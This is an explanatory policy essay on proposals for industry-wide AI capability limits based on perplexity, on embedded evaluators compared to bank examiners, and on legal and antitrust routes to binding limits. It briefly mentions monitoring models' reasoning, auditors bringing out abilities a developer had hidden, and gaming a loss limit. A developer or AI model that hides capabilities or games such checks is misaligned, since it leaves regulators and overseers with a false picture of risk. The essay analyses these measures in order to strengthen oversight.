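American companies had already agreed on some general commitments. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The accord's voluntary standards include independent audits and protections against models gaining unintended access to systems (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

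On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued more specifically that developers should compare their models by perplexity or pretraining loss, equivalent measures of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Publishing OpenAI's figures would show rivals where the company stood, but Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

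The essay proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Before crossing a limit, developers would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would also agree on how to evaluate new models and test the safety arguments for them by the time anyone first used the models.

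Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not predict what they will be. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. At the pace that Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, going from 0.8 to 0.7 takes less than eight months. At the earlier pace, it would have taken four and a half years. If a limit at 0.7 is meant to leave time for a new monitoring method, work on that method has to start well before any model reaches it.

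On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader case for common limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, identifies two principles in the essay. Limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

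The second principle would put the burden of proof on the developer, as a good margin should. But the essay does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed a limit. A limit set "relative to people" is also hard to measure. If people become more capable mainly because they use AI, a limit that rises with their abilities could rise whenever AI improves.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4, welcoming the proposal and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

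### Which measure a common margin could use

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) summarises Kaplan's reply that a limit on pretraining loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning, push research towards it, and be easy to evade. According to Faisal, Kaplan also notes that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Outsiders can compare the shapes of the loss curves but not their heights.

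The problem of units is the easiest to fix. Models predict text in tokens, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models get a lower perplexity per token and would look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring error per character removes this difference. If two models predict the same 600-character passage with the same total error, they have the same error per character, even though the model that uses more tokens has a lower error per token.

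| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the passage | 120 | 120 |
| Tokens in the passage | 130 | 170 |
| Loss per token | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Loss per character | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On loss per token, B seems close to Pachocki's window and A seems far from it. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for all the leading companies. That party should keep the texts secret and replace them regularly, because a developer that knew them could train its model to predict them badly.

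Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers the best evidence so far on how much progress a limit on pretraining would miss. The analysis covers 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. With the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model held fixed, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

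On this estimate, a limit that stopped all progress in pretraining would roughly halve the pace. If index scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, yearly growth would fall from ninefold to about threefold, and a margin of 5.2× would last 17 months instead of nine. The extra eight months would be useful, but the margin would still run out if the developer did nothing else.

The true effect could be smaller. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models, especially if companies respond to a limit by shifting effort to later training. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. But Ivanov got similar results with web text, code and other material, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice to test on code distorts the measure.

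Kaplan worries that a limit could push research into reinforcement learning. That would be more serious than a loophole that lets progress slow less than intended, because developers could come to rely more on the training stage that is more likely to produce misbehaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in which measure the industry chooses, but the argument doesn't depend on either company's motives.

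Regulators already risked making this mistake with training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observed that governments were writing rules that assumed larger pretraining runs would produce the most advanced AI, just as companies were turning to other methods.

Bank supervisors combine a risk-weighted requirement with a leverage ratio because banks game the two in different ways. A common AI margin could similarly use an overall capability score as the main measure and pretraining loss as a backstop, with the stricter result applying. A developer that moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning would then do better on the backstop but not on the main measure. Mowshowitz wants all leading companies to start by publishing how loss changes within their own families of models, which would be useful even before anyone can compare loss levels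 across companies.

An absolute limit on loss also affects competitors unequally. If a leader with a loss of 0.78 and a follower with a loss of 0.85 on the same scale both improve by 0.156 a year, the leader reaches a limit of 0.70 after about six months and the follower after about eleven and a half. If the limit stays in place that long, the leader loses its entire lead in pretraining. This may be acceptable if safety requires the limit, but the leader has a strong reason to oppose it and followers have a reason to ask for it early.

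A margin based on months of progress would apply the same formula to every developer from the start. Developers that improve faster would need a larger multiple, which seems fair because the same distance gives them less time to react.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor would have to confirm that a developer had measured correctly, look for manipulation, and decide whether the developer had qualified to pass a limit. Larsen and colleagues say that besides reading the developer's training data and methods, auditors might need to train a model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. They could not do this through an ordinary customer account.

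Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners, government staff who work inside a large bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

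In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements let outsiders see much more than they could a year earlier, and METR now works inside two of the main rivals. If its agreements allow, it could test both companies' models with the same methods, as bank supervisors do with common portfolios. But a company with even narrow rights to redact can remove what matters most, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment showed. A regulator should see the full version, and the published one should mark every cut. Requests for delay should have a fixed limit, perhaps 30 days, so that a company can't hold back a warning until after a launch.

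The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have access like a bank examiner's, but they lack the examiner's power. A bank examiner works for an agency that can restrict the bank's business, and the bank can't send the examiner away. The evaluators work for private organisations that have no legal power to stop a training run, and they are there because the companies agreed to let them in.

Banking also shows that placing examiners inside a company is not enough to ensure effective oversight. In early 2012, a unit of JPMorgan Chase built up large positions in credit derivatives that later lost more than $6 billion, even though dozens of examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the unit had broken its risk limits more than 300 times in four months, and that a new model had cut its reported risk by half. The supervisor had received some reports of these problems but had not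 followed them up.

Examiners can also adopt the bank's point of view, which economists call capture. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the crisis. Beim's report described excessive deference to banks, and one interviewee said capture had set in within three weeks. Examiners who depend on a bank for information have to stay on good terms with it, and some may hope to work there later.

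AI evaluators have even more reason to go easy on a company. Few people have the necessary skills, evaluators often know the staff they evaluate, and a company can decline to renew an agreement. Bank regulators rotate examiners, and American law makes senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they recently examined. AI evaluators could adopt both rules. They should also be paid from a common fund, and a company that ends an evaluator's access should have to announce it and explain why.

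Developers should not choose their evaluators freely either. Before the financial crisis, American banks could choose among federal supervisors by changing their legal form. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress later abolished the agency. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied banks that state and federal agencies took turns examining. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, so the choice of examiner can change the result even when the rule is the same.

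### What the law requires

Only a government can make a margin binding on a developer that doesn't want one. OpenAI now calls for mandatory federal requirements based on capability, saying that frontier labs largely set their own rules (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The company also backed two California bills that would set up a process for approving independent assessors and create standards for AI auditors. It would prefer Congress to regulate assessors, but expects similar state laws to become a national baseline in the meantime.

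California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Each developer decides what to commit to in its framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so the law makes a shrinking margin visible but doesn't prevent it.

The EU's rules go further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risk, and its Code of Practice asks signatories for an "appropriate" safety margin. The rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, so the EU can put pressure on foreign developers much as New York and London could on foreign banks in 1987. The rules may have less effect on a model that a company uses only internally and outside Europe.

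*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals in the US Congress as of December 4, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Rule or proposal | Main requirement | Would it fix a margin? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | No, mainly disclosure |
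| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Reduce systemic risk; signatories keep an appropriate margin | It asks for one but sets no size |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | No, though the government could block a model |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before releasing an advanced model | Only if the regulator made a margin a condition of approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | It comes closest, but the government would have to set the limit |

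The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is the only one of the three that would directly address growth between releases. The MONITOR Act's approval would come after training, so a developer could use up its margin with an internal model before the regulator had to decide. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At ninefold yearly growth, effective compute would rise 27-fold in that time, so Congress would need interim rules for the largest runs.

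Lehane wants federal requirements to cover only a handful of well-resourced labs. A narrow scope keeps costs down for small companies and resembles Basel's focus on internationally active banks. But regulators should review the list of covered labs often, since a company not on it could reach a dangerous capability with cheaper methods.

### Agreements among rivals

Developers could agree on a common margin before any law requires one, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Section 1 of the American Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to postpone products or limit their quality might violate it, even if the developers sincerely want to prevent harm. In one case, an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that the association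 could not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

Basel avoided this problem because public authorities made the agreement and then imposed it on banks. AI companies have safer options than a private pact. They can jointly ask a government for regulation, and American law generally protects such requests. Each can also announce its own limit, independent of any deal. Kaplan reads Pachocki's proposal partly as a measure that labs could adopt individually. But a promise that a company is free to withdraw gives its rivals less assurance.

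Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a planned arrangement in advance, though a favourable answer doesn't prevent private lawsuits. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could remove the remaining doubt with a narrow antitrust exemption for safety limits that a public authority has approved and supervises.

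The exemption should not cover prices, customers or the timing of ordinary products. The common margin should also be a minimum that any developer may exceed. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. AI developers could likewise turn a common margin into an agreement not to exceed it.

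Running an agreement requires information about unreleased models and training schedules. If rivals exchange it directly, they may find it easier to coordinate commercially, or may speed up when they see that another company is ahead. They should instead report it to a regulator or evaluator, which can tell each company whether it complies without revealing the others' figures.

### Developers outside the agreement

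All six signatories of the White House accord are American, and a binding American law might still leave out developers abroad. Basel I eventually spread well beyond its original members, with more than 100 countries adopting some version of it. Weak supervision at home could keep a bank out of important markets. Since 1991, for example, a foreign bank opening a branch in the United States has generally had to show that its home supervisor oversees the whole group.

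Governments of large AI markets could apply the same kind of pressure by requiring developers to meet the common margin in order to sell there or rent large amounts of computing power from companies there. This would work best on developers that need foreign customers or data centres. It would work badly on those with their own computing power and a large home market, and hardly at all for models whose weights anyone can download.

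How much this matters depends on the members' lead. Suppose everyone's effective compute grows ninefold a year and the members are six months ahead of the best outsider, which gives them a threefold lead. If the agreement slows the members to threefold growth and the outsider continues at the old pace, the outsider catches up in a year. It may take longer if the outsider relies on the members' published methods and models, which would also advance more slowly. Members can use that year to build safeguards and negotiate with the outsider, but the limit probably won't hold for much longer without the outsider's cooperation.

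No member should decide alone that an outsider has come too close. Stanciuc reports that Altman said at a conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. Yet OpenAI's framework lets it lower some requirements when a rival is less careful, and Anthropic's promise to delay applies only while it leads. Under a common rule, the authority that set the margin would examine the evidence about the outsider and announce any change for all members at once. It would also keep a minimum that no outsider's conduct could lower, because a developer's carelessness abroad doesn't make another dangerous model any safer.
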